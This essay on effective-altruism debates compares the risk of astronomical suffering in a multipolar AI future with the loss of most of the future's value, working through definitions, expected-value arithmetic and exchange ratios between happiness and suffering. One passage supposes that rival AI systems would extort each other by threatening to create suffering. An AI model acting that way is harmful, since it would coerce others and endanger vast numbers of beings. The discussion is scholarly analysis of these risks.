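# Suffering risks from a world of many competing AI systems, compared with losing part of the future's value

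## The claim and the terms it uses

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. This is commonly taken to mean far more suffering than Earth has held in its whole history, though writers dispute the exact threshold. Much of the literature on s-risks concerns artificial intelligence, because AI systems may come to control far more resources than any present state. Some writers think that a future with many rival AI systems carries a larger s-risk than a future under one power. Another worry is that rivals will waste their resources on outdoing each other, leaving a future much poorer than it could have been, though perhaps still worth having. The dispute is over which of these worries should count for more.

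An exchange from June 2026 compares suffering risks (s-risks) with losing part of the future's value. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, whether they agreed that multipolar worlds, in which no single power dominates, will "compete away" more than 90% of the net value that would otherwise survive. Dawn Drescher chose the strongest level of agreement and wrote in a comment that even this felt like an understatement. Drescher considers s-risks vastly more likely in the multipolar world that we are heading for, and vastly worse than a loss of 90%, but added that "will" expresses too high a probability for an s-risk and that "might" is the right word.

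The comment contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- (a) The probability claim: an s-risk is more probable in a multipolar world than in a unipolar one, where a single power can overrule all others.
- (b) The severity claim: an outcome with astronomical suffering is worse than an outcome that merely loses 90% of the value.
- (c) The expected-loss claim: the s-risk therefore adds more to the expected loss than the waste does.

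Drescher did not state the expected-loss claim explicitly, but it is the natural reading of a maximal vote from someone who thinks the outcome is less than likely. Miles Tidmarsh, one of the pollsters, conceded in reply that s-risks "do break the scale", on which full agreement meant certainty.

None of the three claims implies that an s-risk is more probable than a loss of value, and Drescher's remark about "will" and "might" suggests the opposite. The probability claim compares only how likely s-risks are in two kinds of world. A person can accept all three claims and still expect that rivalry, if it does damage, will nearly always do so through waste.

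### One power or several

The usual word for a single dominant power is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. A singleton may contain any number of people who disagree with each other, as a liberal state does. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

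A multipolar world has several independent powers with comparable influence, none of which can overrule the rest. These powers may be AI systems or the groups that direct them. LessWrong's wiki entry *Multipolar Scenarios* uses a looser definition, which requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world. Neither definition specifies whether humans or AI systems are in charge, so Paolo Bova, another respondent to the poll, answered it for two cases. In the first, humans keep control of their AI systems and race each other. In the second, the AI systems compete for goals of their own. Evidence about the first case, much of it from models of technology races between firms or states, may not apply to the second.

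The definition of a singleton also affects how bad multipolar worlds look. Bostrom counts a civilisation as a singleton if all its members converge on the same values, or if they all follow one self-enforcing moral code. Under this broad definition, rivals that learn to cooperate well enough no longer count as multipolar, so multipolar worlds look bad partly because the definition excludes the good ones. The narrower test, whether one power can overrule all others, avoids this because a world with a treaty among equals stays multipolar however well the treaty works.

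### Net value and expected value

The net value of a future is everything good in it minus everything bad, on some stated moral view. Any estimate of lost value depends on that view and on the baseline future used for comparison. Ozzie Gooen, replying to the same poll statement, thought it likely that humanity would settle on a future worth 90% less than Gooen's own ideal, but attributed this to differences in values, not to the number of powers. The loss could be far smaller, or even negative, if measured against what a single dominant power would have achieved.

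Value lost is the gap between a future and its baseline, as a share of the baseline. If the baseline is worth 100 units, a future worth 10 has lost 90%, and a future worth −50 has lost 150%. Any loss above 100% means a net-negative future, in which the bad outweighs the good and an empty universe would have been better. Taken literally, the poll's phrase "more than 90%" therefore covers both a good future with little of the baseline's value and a terrible one. Drescher evidently took it to mean only the good kind, and the comparison only makes sense on that reading.

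Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, the future has a 95% chance of being worth 100 and a 5% chance of being worth −1,000. The expected value is 95 − 50 = 45. Compared with a certain 100, the expected loss is 55, and all of it comes from the outcome with a 5% chance.

The same arithmetic shows why the severity claim does not establish the expected-loss claim. Suppose, again for illustration, that a multipolar world has a 60% chance of losing 90 of its 100 units to waste and a 2% chance of an s-risk outcome. The expected loss from waste is 0.60 × 90 = 54 units. If the s-risk outcome is worth −5,000 units, it is a loss of 5,100, and the expected loss from it is 0.02 × 5,100 = 102 units, nearly twice that from waste. If it is worth −1,000, the expected loss is only 22. Both s-risk outcomes are far worse than losing 90 units,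 but only the first produces a larger expected loss than waste does. Because waste is thirty times as probable in this example, the s-risk outcome must be more than thirty times as large a loss to produce the larger expected loss.

Even if s-risk dominates the expected loss in the multipolar world, the choice between the two kinds of world also depends on the probability claim. Suppose the unipolar world in this example has a 1.9% chance of the same −5,000 outcome. Replacing many powers with one would then lower the expected loss from s-risk by only about 5 units. S-risk is a strong reason to aim for one kind of world over the other only if the two probabilities differ substantially.

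### Why the numbers could be so large

A loss of thousands of units against a baseline of 100 is possible because the future might hold far more beings than exist today. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, points to the settlement of space, which would open up resources far beyond Earth's, and to minds on computers that could use them. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, adds that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of the energy its star gives off, so a civilisation that harvested more of it could run orders of magnitude more thought than biology does. Growth in the number of beings has gone badly before. While technology plausibly raised the average quality of human life, the meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on and about 70 billion a year by 2020, according to figures DiGiovanni cites.

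Size alone favours neither side, since a huge population could be happy. But a larger population allows for both more happiness and more suffering, and even a small share of miserable lives could come to an enormous total.

### The assumption about digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It might be a detailed copy of a human brain, a simulated animal or an AI system that engineers built from scratch. If a digital mind can suffer, somebody could multiply its suffering by copying the software, which is about as easy as copying any other file. Tomasik extends the worry to "suffering subroutines", algorithms inside a larger AI system that resemble the pain programs of a brain closely enough to count as suffering.

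Much of the case for s-risks assumes that such minds can suffer, but philosophers disagree about whether they can. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) distinguish consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience, from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Suffering requires sentience. Substrate neutrality holds that things made of different materials, such as carbon and silicon, can be conscious. Biological essentialism holds that only living things can be, perhaps because consciousness depends on metabolism or on particular biological structures, and its strong forms rule out digital suffering. Fernandez and colleagues lean towards neutrality. They also judge that the worst possible mistake would be to deny consciousness to AI systems that have it, but this judgment is about the stakes and isn't evidence that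 AI systems will be conscious.

Respondents to the 2026 poll also had a version of this argument. Tristan Katz objected that nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI, and that any appearance of suffering deserves great scepticism because developers train language models to respond as humans do. Jasmine Brazilek answered that people would be just as confused if artificial consciousness were the default as if it were impossible, so the confusion supports neither side. The two points are compatible, because Katz's removes one sort of evidence for digital suffering without supplying any against it, which leaves the probability somewhere between zero and one. To take an invented figure, a 50% chance that digital minds can feel at all would halve the expected suffering in every scenario that depends on them. It would also halve their expected happiness, which makes up much of the value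 in the most optimistic futures, so the doubt reduces both sides of the comparison.

Some scenarios would still involve suffering even if no computer ever feels anything. People could spread wild animals to other planets, where most of the offspring would die in pain soon after birth, as they do on Earth. A cruel ruler with powerful technology could keep a large biological population in misery. Rival powers could threaten each other's human populations. But the scenarios that involve simulations and subroutines would no longer count, and they account for most of the scale. Terraforming a planet would take at least thousands of years by the estimates that Tomasik reports, whereas human-level digital intelligence should take a few hundred at most. The spread of wildlife is the remaining scenario that could most plausibly cause suffering on an astronomical scale, but it has no special connection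 to rivalry, because a single power that valued nature could do it too. A firm biological essentialist therefore has reason to doubt the severity claim, and some reason to doubt the probability claim as well.

### How the argument developed

The idea that many powers might do worse than one is older than the word "s-risk". Bostrom argued that only a singleton might be able to solve certain coordination problems: arms races, a race into space that uses up the resources everyone is competing for, and evolutionary competition that leads to a dystopia. The drawback was that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* discussed multipolar scenarios and used that term for them.

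Tomasik shifted the focus to suffering, and put the probability that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%. This is a guess about total suffering and doesn't count happiness, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that the future will be net negative. Tomasik took from Bostrom the worry that competition would replace human values with whatever competes best, and added that a singleton might not preserve them either. Tomasik also raises the possibility that AI systems at war would simulate battles in enough detail for the simulated fighters to matter morally.

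*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term. It distinguishes s-risks from existential risks, Bostrom's category for extinction and anything else that permanently ruins humanity's potential. It compares working to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, some of them terrible. The lottery becomes less attractive the more weight a person gives to suffering. The paper also mentions, in a single sentence, that if one faction is compassionate and another is not, the second could extort the first by threatening to create suffering. Because extortion takes at least two parties, this mechanism ties s-risks to multipolar worlds in particular.

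Writers in the field disagree about how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, held that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst of them are much less likely than extinction.

The sentence about extortion led to a research programme. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF Research agenda* announced a plan to use tools from game theory and international relations to study how to avoid conflict between transformative AI systems, meaning those powerful enough to change the course of civilisation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to reduce s-risks, now lists the plan as its own 2020 agenda. The Center prioritised this work because, it said, strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected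 suffering. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems remain its main concern, though its experimental work now deals with how language models acquire malicious personas.

The Center published Tomasik's essay, Althaus and Gloor's essay, and DiGiovanni's guide, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be. Knutsson (2025) is affiliated with Stockholm University and another group, the Center for Reducing Suffering. His *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* weighs astronomical suffering, extinction and the failure to create positive value against one another, partly because a measure that reduces one risk may increase another.

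### The order of the comparison

Anyone testing Drescher's claims first has to define what counts as an s-risk, since a higher threshold makes the risk less probable but more severe. They then need a common scale for good and terrible futures, which means choosing how much happiness, if any, makes up for a given amount of suffering. Next, they have to estimate the chance that the world will be multipolar. They need to test each route from rivalry to suffering separately, because a threat between two AI systems works quite differently from the slow pressure of economic or evolutionary competition. They also have to ask the same questions about a world with a single dominant power, because a danger that is just as great there is no argument against a multipolar world. Only then can they multiply and add their estimates. Because so many of the inputs will be guesses, the last step is to collect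 other people's guesses and find a way to score them.

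## How to define an s-risk so that it can be compared

Writers have defined s-risks in several ways since 2016. All the definitions are meant to cover a future in which almost everyone is in agony, but they differ on whether to include futures with a great deal of suffering and far more happiness. Those futures account for most of the difficulty in comparing s-risks with lost value. A loss of 90% of the future's value refers to the balance of good and bad, which we can't calculate from the amount of suffering alone.

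### An absolute amount of suffering

The common definition, which compares future suffering with all the suffering in Earth's history, goes back to Althaus and Gloor's original essay. The Center for Reducing Suffering uses almost the same wording. The advantage of this definition is that the standard of comparison stays fixed, so two people can apply it without agreeing on a forecast or on how much happiness makes up for suffering. They don't need a precise figure for Earth's past suffering either, because the outcomes that worry people would exceed it many times over.

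An example that the Center on Long-Term Risk has kept in its later edition of the essay shows the drawback. In it, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. Althaus and Gloor class this as an s-risk but not as an existential risk. The unhappy beings would outnumber today's human population more than a million billion times. But they would make up only one in ten billion of that future's inhabitants, and at that rate today's Earth would have about one unhappy person.

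A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum extended the point by imagining two civilisations, each spread across most of the stars. One is a near-utopia in which one person in 100 billion gets a headache each year. In the other, everyone is tortured all the time. Both are s-risks under the absolute definition. If existential risk were defined in the same way, as any loss of welfare much larger than all the welfare Earth has known, then settling one star system fewer out of 10²⁰ would be an existential risk too. The critic complained that discussions of s-risk shift between hellish futures and excellent ones with some suffering in them, because the same word covers both.

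People sympathetic to suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering extra weight or strict priority, replied that "existential risk" is just as frustrating a term, because it covers both an empty universe and a permanent dystopia. On a suffering-focused view, the dystopia is far worse. The two seem similarly bad only to someone who thinks the absence of happy lives is about as bad as the presence of miserable ones.

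That is a fair criticism of the term "existential risk", but it doesn't justify the absolute definition. As the critic pointed out, even someone who cares only about suffering should ignore the headaches if the torture has any appreciable chance of happening. An existential catastrophe at least marks a point beyond which humanity cannot recover. Nothing comparable happens when total suffering passes the s-risk threshold, so an outcome just below the threshold deserves almost as much concern as one just above it.

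### The worst kind of existential risk

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk, Max Daniel instead tried to include how bad the outcome is in the definition. Daniel started from a grid of Bostrom's that sorts risks by scope (how many individuals a risk would affect) and severity (how bad the outcome would be for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but has the smallest scope. Lifelong torture with no chance of escape is more severe still. Human extinction has a very large scope, since it affects all future generations, and it removes everything valuable.

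Daniel ranked s-risks as worse than extinction in both scope and severity, because they threaten all sentient life in the universe and add things that are bad in themselves as well as removing what is good. He compared their severity to that of the lives of chickens in battery cages, which many people consider so bad that it would be better not to bring the chickens into existence. On this account, s-risks are about as severe as factory farming and much larger in scope, which makes them the worst subclass of existential risk.

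The formal wording in the talk is weaker than the picture. It requires "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far beyond everything in Earth's history. The word "severe" rules out the headaches but not a happy civilisation with a tortured minority. Daniel conceded this with the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. That universe is an s-risk by the formal wording, but someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard it as humanity reaching its full potential, in which case it isn't an existential risk.

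Defining s-risks as the worst risks also has a drawback. It makes Drescher's severity claim, that an s-risk is worse than losing 90% of the future's value, true whatever the facts are, so the whole argument depends on how probable such outcomes are. Daniel warned against concluding that the worst risks are the most important, because that ignores how likely a risk is, how easily anyone could reduce it, and how many people already work on it. Under the absolute definition, the severity claim depends on the facts, and it is false for some s-risks. Unless suffering gets an enormous weight, the future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings is far better than one that has lost 90% of its value.

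### A threshold that depends on what people expect

The definition changed after a dispute over a charity's mission statement. In late 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund* announced new grants for work on what it called "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI. A reader pointed out that, under this wording, a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones would be a worst case, and called it "a pretty amazing outcome". One of the fund's managers agreed that the wording was a problem and suggested reserving the term for the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the expected suffering. That manager personally thought human extinction would be less bad than the future the reader described, while a colleague thought that future vastly better than extinction.

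The fund reworded its mission to "the worst s-risks", and the Center on Long-Term Risk later redefined s-risks as risks of events that bring about cosmically significant amounts of suffering, where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. The Center counts only action-relevant suffering in that expectation, meaning suffering that somebody could influence. Otherwise, a vast amount of suffering that nobody could influence would make every preventable catastrophe look small.

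The new definition deals with the awkward example as long as something much worse is possible. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with 6 × 10³⁴ unhappy beings, and that this is the main source of expected suffering. The expected number of unhappy beings is then 6 × 10³², and 10²⁵ is about one sixty-millionth of that, which few people would call significant.

Another commenter on the fund's announcement found a flaw in the new definition, which would exclude a terrible outcome because it was almost certain to happen. Suppose that a catastrophe is 99.9999999% certain and would cause 1,000 units of suffering. Expected future suffering already includes 999.999999 of those units, so the catastrophe raises the expectation by only a millionth of a unit when it happens, which is too little to make it an s-risk.

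The same commenter suggested two ways to fix the definition. The first is to count an event as an s-risk if the difference in suffering between the future where it happens and the future where it doesn't is large relative to expected suffering. In this example, the difference is 1,000 units and expected suffering is just under 1,000, so the catastrophe again counts as an s-risk. The second is to compare the suffering from the event with the suffering expected from all other causes.

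Both repairs have the odd consequence, which the commenter acknowledged, that an event can stop being an s-risk just because an unrelated event becomes more likely. Take an event that would cause 100 units of suffering and has a 50% chance, and an unrelated one that would cause 10,000 units and has a 0.1% chance. Expected suffering is 50 + 10 = 60 units, so the smaller event's 100 units are clearly significant. If new evidence raises the chance of the larger event to 50%, expected suffering rises to 5,050 units. The smaller event's 100 units are only 2% of that, so it no longer counts as an s-risk. A defender of the definition has since granted that it isn't rigorous enough to withstand much scrutiny, but considers it a useful pointer to what matters.

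Defining an s-risk relative to the expected amount of suffering may well be good enough for someone choosing where to donate, since a donor wants to know which sources of suffering are large compared with the rest. But it works badly for estimating probabilities. Each forecaster would have to settle the expected amount of suffering before deciding what counted as an s-risk, and two forecasters with different expectations would be estimating the chance of different things.

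DiGiovanni avoids some of this by referring to suffering that is significant "relative to the scale of the long-term future as a whole". This compares the suffering with the size of the future and doesn't depend on probabilities. One unhappy being in ten billion falls far short of this standard. Daniel's universe, with a quarter of its space full of suffering, easily meets it, even for someone who thinks that universe is good on balance.

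Sotala and Gloor graded the outcomes. They use "astronomical suffering outcome" for one that involves a vast amount of suffering, which can occur in a future that is good overall. In a "net suffering outcome", suffering outweighs happiness. Of all these concepts, net suffering comes closest to what a comparison with lost value requires, because it concerns the balance between suffering and happiness. To use it, we need to state how we weigh the two and over what period, since one terrible century in a long and happy history is net suffering at the time but not over the whole history.

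### What counts as losing the future's value

Losing part of the future's value has also been defined in a series of ways, the simplest being extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) reject that definition as too narrow. They describe a totalitarian regime that nobody can escape, which lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Most of the damage was done when the regime took over, long before the extinction.

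Bostrom's definition handles that case, because it covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Ord later dropped the separate mention of extinction, since extinction destroys the potential too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find "potential" difficult because it sounds like something a civilisation either has or lacks. If the regime leaves a slight chance of escape, its arrival still seems to be an existential catastrophe. But if people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, and it seems odd to have called it an existential catastrophe.

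They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The regime's arrival is one because it removes most of the expected value, and if the remaining hope of escape later disappears, that is another. They call a successful escape an existential eucatastrophe because it causes a large gain in expected value.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys these choices and argues that "potential" ends up meaning expected value anyway. If potential were the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would leave it untouched. If it were the value expected on the assumption that humanity behaves as well as it can, the assumption itself would exclude many of the dictatorships that people worry about. One of Greaves's candidate definitions can be written as an inequality.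 An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

where V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value, and E[V | C] is its expected value given that C happens. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The bracket on the right is the amount at stake, measured as everything that extinction would take away.

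This candidate counts bad news as a catastrophe. Suppose a dictatorship is permanent, but only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, expected value given the discovery drops sharply, although the harm was done at the takeover. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would bring about, a method called counterfactual imaging, under which the discovery changes little. Catastrophes that people already know about remain a problem, similar to the flaw in the relative definition of s-risks. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone knew it, then by 2023 the expected value of the future already reflects that fact, and the takeover no longer appears to lower it. Greaves replies that a catastrophe can be judged relative to the time before it happened. A defender of the relative definition could say the same about a near-certain s-risk, but this only helps if the s-risk was not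 always near-certain.

Greaves also considers whether to require that the loss be permanent, using a case in which a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people in this century who live in unmitigated torture. They outnumber all the people expected from 2200 onwards. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and history returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as that from extinction, but Greaves's preferred definition excludes the case by requiring permanence, on the grounds that nobody regards a short spike of suffering as a realistic danger. That requirement is reasonable in a survey of existential catastrophes, but it would be a mistake in a comparison with s-risks because it would exclude an outcome full of suffering merely because the suffering ended.

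All of this assumes that extinction would be a great loss, as Greaves acknowledges. Someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering may reject that assumption, and the inequality then gives absurd results. If the expected value of the future is −20, the value after extinction is 0, and α is 90%, the right-hand side is 0.9 × (−20) = −18. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −18, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. An event that improves the expected value from −20 to −5 also counts, because its loss is −15.

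Here we compare whole futures, so the simplest measure is the value that a future turns out to have. Greaves's main worry about measuring value after the fact is that trivial events become catastrophes, as when helping somebody across the road unforeseeably leads to a dictatorship a century later. That worry doesn't arise here because we aren't trying to blame a particular event. We will need expected value again later, when we give each possible future a probability.

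### Three futures under each definition

Let the baseline be a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and no suffering, and call its value 100. An empty future is worth 0. For simplicity, one unhappy being cancels out one happy being. The three futures to classify are these:

- A mostly happy future has the same 10³⁵ happy beings plus 10²⁵ unhappy ones. It is worth 99.99999999.
- A meagre future achieves 5% of the possible value and contains no suffering. It is worth 5, a loss of 95%.
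- A net-negative future has 4 × 10³⁴ happy beings and 6 × 10³⁴ unhappy ones, all of them suffering severely. It is worth 40 − 60 = −20, a loss of 120%.

| Definition | Mostly happy future | Meagre future | Net-negative future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more suffering than in Earth's history | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worst subclass of existential risk | No | No | Yes |
| Significant relative to expected suffering | No, if much worse futures have a real chance | No | Yes, unless people already expected it (on one reading) |
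| Significant relative to the scale of the future | No | No | Yes |
| Net suffering over the whole future | No | No | Yes |
| Premature extinction | No | No | No |
| Destruction of potential | No | Yes, if permanent | Yes, if permanent |
| Loss of more than 90% of value | No | Yes | Yes |

The mostly happy future is clearly an s-risk only under the absolute definition. The meagre future isn't an s-risk under any definition, although it has lost nearly everything that could have made the future good. Only the net-negative future can both meet an s-risk definition and lose more than 90% of the value, and this overlap limits how the probabilities of an s-risk and of such a loss can compare.

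### Why a net-negative future cannot be the more probable outcome

Suppose an empty future has value zero, the baseline future has value B, and the actual future has value V. The share of value lost is then 1 − V/B. If B is positive and V is negative, this share is greater than 1, so every net-negative future has also lost more than 90% of the baseline's value.

A set of outcomes cannot be less probable than one of its parts, so

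P(net-negative future) ≤ P(loss of more than 90%).

Every net-negative future also loses more than 90% of the baseline value, so by definition a net-negative future can't be more likely than a loss of that size. No discovery about AI systems or digital minds could change this. The two would be equally likely only if every loss that large were also net-negative. In an invented example, there is a 25% chance of a future that is good but worth less than a tenth of the baseline, a 10% chance of an empty future and a 4% chance of a net-negative one. The chance of losing more than 90% is then 25 + 10 + 4 = 39%, compared with 4% for a net-negative future.

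S-risks can be more probable than a loss of more than 90% only if some of the futures that count as s-risks keep at least a tenth of the baseline's value, and so are net positive. The absolute definition allows this. If the example also includes a 55% chance of a vast, happy civilisation with a small miserable minority, the chance of an s-risk in the absolute sense is 55 + 4 = 59%, well above 39%. DiGiovanni's phrase allows it as well, because a universe that is one quarter suffering can have a positive net value.

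The usual mistake is to take the probability from the absolute definition and the severity from a hellish future. With the numbers above, that would mean multiplying 59% by a loss of 120 units, for an expected loss of about 71 units, which is nearly fifteen times too large. The net-negative future has only a 4% chance, so it contributes 0.04 × 120 = 4.8 units, and the happy civilisation with its small minority adds almost nothing.

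Narrowing the other category also removes the constraint. If "loss of value" means only futures that are still worth having but fall below a tenth of the baseline, as Drescher seems to have meant, the two categories no longer overlap. Their probabilities in the example are 25% and 4%, but different evidence could reverse which is more probable. Anyone who claims that one is more probable should therefore say whether they also count the terrible futures as losses.

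Whether the baseline is positive depends on the moral view. If happiness has no value of its own and no amount of it can make up for any suffering, the best possible future is worth zero, so "losing 90% of its value" has no meaning. On less extreme views the baseline may be positive, but which futures are net-negative depends on how much weight suffering gets. Daniel's universe is worth half as much as a fully happy one if suffering and happiness count equally. It is worth nothing if suffering counts three times as much, and it is net-negative at any higher weight.

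## How to put good and terrible futures on one scale

A scale for futures needs a zero, a unit and a baseline. Two people who choose these differently can agree on every fact about a future and still report very different losses.

### Zero, unit and baseline

The zero point on the scale is usually an empty future, meaning one with nobody who can feel anything. Writers often use human extinction as a stand-in, but humans could die out without leaving the future empty. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation if only humans died out, and gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

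Forethought measures value as the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe. By this measure, a takeover by an AI that feels nothing would count as very negative if it kept out aliens who would have flourished, even though nobody suffered. Forethought therefore suggests setting zero at such a takeover instead. An empty future is a better zero for a comparison with s-risks, because a negative value then always means that the future itself contains more bad than good.

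Moving the zero changes the percentage losses but not the differences in value. The earlier futures worth 10 and −50 lose 90% and 150% of a baseline of 100. If we instead set the zero at a wild Earth without people, which was worth 10 on the old scale, the baseline is worth 90 and the two futures are worth 0 and −60, so the losses become 100% and 167%. The futures are still 90 and 150 units below the baseline. Expected losses in units depend only on these gaps, so they stay the same when the zero moves, but whether a future loses "more than 90%" can depend on where the zero is.

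*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets the value of extinction at 0 and that of a "best feasible future" at 1, meaning a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It defines the values in between by gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. The same method extends below zero. For example, if certain extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a 99% chance of the best feasible future and a 1% chance of a terrible one, the terrible future must be worth −99, because 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

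For Drescher's comparison, the future we would get without competition between powers is a better baseline than the best feasible future. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, expects a future without a catastrophe to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Measured that way, the poll's loss of more than 90% would be likely with or without the competition. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warned that a future worth 0.0001 on this scale can sound barren when it might be far better than today's world.

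The share of value lost, 1 − V/B, works only if that baseline is positive. If the baseline is worth −20 and the actual future −40, the formula gives a loss of 1 − 2 = −100%, which looks like a large gain even though the future is twice as bad as the baseline. A future worth −5 is better than the baseline, but the formula gives a loss of 75%. Anyone whose moral view makes the baseline zero or negative should report the difference, B − V, which is a loss of 20 units in the first case and a gain of 15 in the second.

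### The exchange ratio

The simplest formula for a future that contains both happiness and suffering is

V = H − kS

where H is the total happiness, S is the total suffering, and k is the exchange ratio, the number of units of happiness that make up for one unit of suffering. Suppose, for illustration, that H = 100 and S = 5, and that the baseline has the same happiness and no suffering.

| Exchange ratio k | Value V | Share of the baseline's value lost |
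|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 − 5 = 95 | 5% |
| 10 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 − 500 = −400 | 500% |

Every row describes the same future with a different k. The value reaches zero at k = 20, which is H divided by S. People who use a k below 20 therefore disagree with people who use a k above 20 about whether this future is better than nothing, and more evidence about AI could not settle their disagreement.

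The formula assumes that happiness and suffering come in amounts that we can add and subtract, and Knutsson (2017) doubts that anyone has explained how. He compares the problem to asking whether it takes more energy to produce a unit of fear or a unit of pride, which nobody could answer without knowing what the units are. One proposal uses the smallest difference a subject can notice as the unit. But a machine built to run through as many noticeable differences as possible might not strike us as suffering very badly. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain to Animal Welfare*, argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are different types of experience, not opposite ends of one scale. If that is right, k has to convert one type of experience into another as well as weigh it morally.

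A forecaster can still fix the units by convention, such as one very good day for H and one day of severe pain for S, but risks counting the severity of the pain twice. Suppose H is 100. One person records 5 units of suffering and uses k = 100 because severe pain matters so much. Another includes the severity in the measurement, records 500 units and uses k = 1. Both get 100 − 500 = −400. Someone who combines the second person's 500 units with the first person's k of 100 gets 100 − 50,000 = −49,900.

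### The moral views behind the ratio

Classical utilitarianism sets k at 1, treating equal units of pain and pleasure as equally important, so nobody has to defend a particular weight. The difficulty is how people feel about extreme pain. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* points out that most of us can't think of any experience so good that we would accept torture of the same length to have it.

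A classical utilitarian can reply that the worst pains we know are larger than the best pleasures we know. In one minute an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing but can't gain anything comparable, so we would expect evolution to make the pain of injury more intense than the pleasure of sex. If so, the refusal to trade is evidence about S, and k can stay at 1. This reply doesn't answer the separate objection that the people who enjoy the happiness are usually not the people who suffer.

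Weighted suffering-focused views set k above 1. In a footnote to the collected *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate for k of around 4 to 10, from unpublished draft work on how to act under moral uncertainty. In the example above, the value would be 80 if k is 4 and 50 if k is 10.

Knutsson offers a case that supports giving suffering some extra weight. Driving a little recklessly to get an injured stranger to hospital seems right if it spares the stranger chronic pain, but exposing pedestrians to the same danger just to make someone's pleasure more intense seems wrong. However, the case concerns which risks we may impose on others, and we can't infer from it how to rank whole futures or whether k should be 4 or 40. Any particular number looks arbitrary and still lets enough bliss outweigh torture. At k = 10, eleven units of bliss outweigh one unit of torture,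 even if the victim would reject the trade.

Some people therefore give extreme suffering strict priority, which no finite k can represent. They rank futures first by the amount of extreme suffering and use everything else only to break ties. This fits the thought that no number of happy strangers could make up for a life of unrelenting agony. But the view needs a line between extreme suffering and the rest, and pain just above the line then matters more than any quantity of pain just below it. The view also makes the loss of happiness almost irrelevant in practice, because any action that changes the expected amount of extreme suffering, however slightly, is better or worse for that reason alone. Someone who holds this view can accept Drescher's severity claim without doing any arithmetic.

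The asymmetry about creating lives instead applies to each life as a whole. As DiGiovanni describes it, creating someone whose life holds more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating someone with a good life is at best neutral. Suppose the 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering all belong to people who don't exist yet. If each of them has a little suffering in a mostly happy life, the future is worth at most 0. If the 5 units of suffering fall on separate people who experience no happiness, the future is worth −5 even at k = 1. H and S are the same in both cases, so they can't represent this view on their own.

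The asymmetry is appealing because a miserable person can complain about having been created, whereas nobody exists to complain when a happy person isn't created. But it has trouble comparing good lives. It treats creating a fairly good life and creating a wonderful one as both neutral, which suggests that neither is better, yet the wonderful life seems clearly better. The asymmetry also doesn't count most of the happiness in the baseline, so it excludes most of what competition could waste.

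### Views that cap the value of a future

Other views cap how good a future can be, which prevents a tiny chance of an enormously good future from justifying near-certain extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all happy, free and living on or near Earth. Few people would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On an uncapped view, the gamble is worth taking if the better future is more than a thousand times as good, and a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies easily could be.

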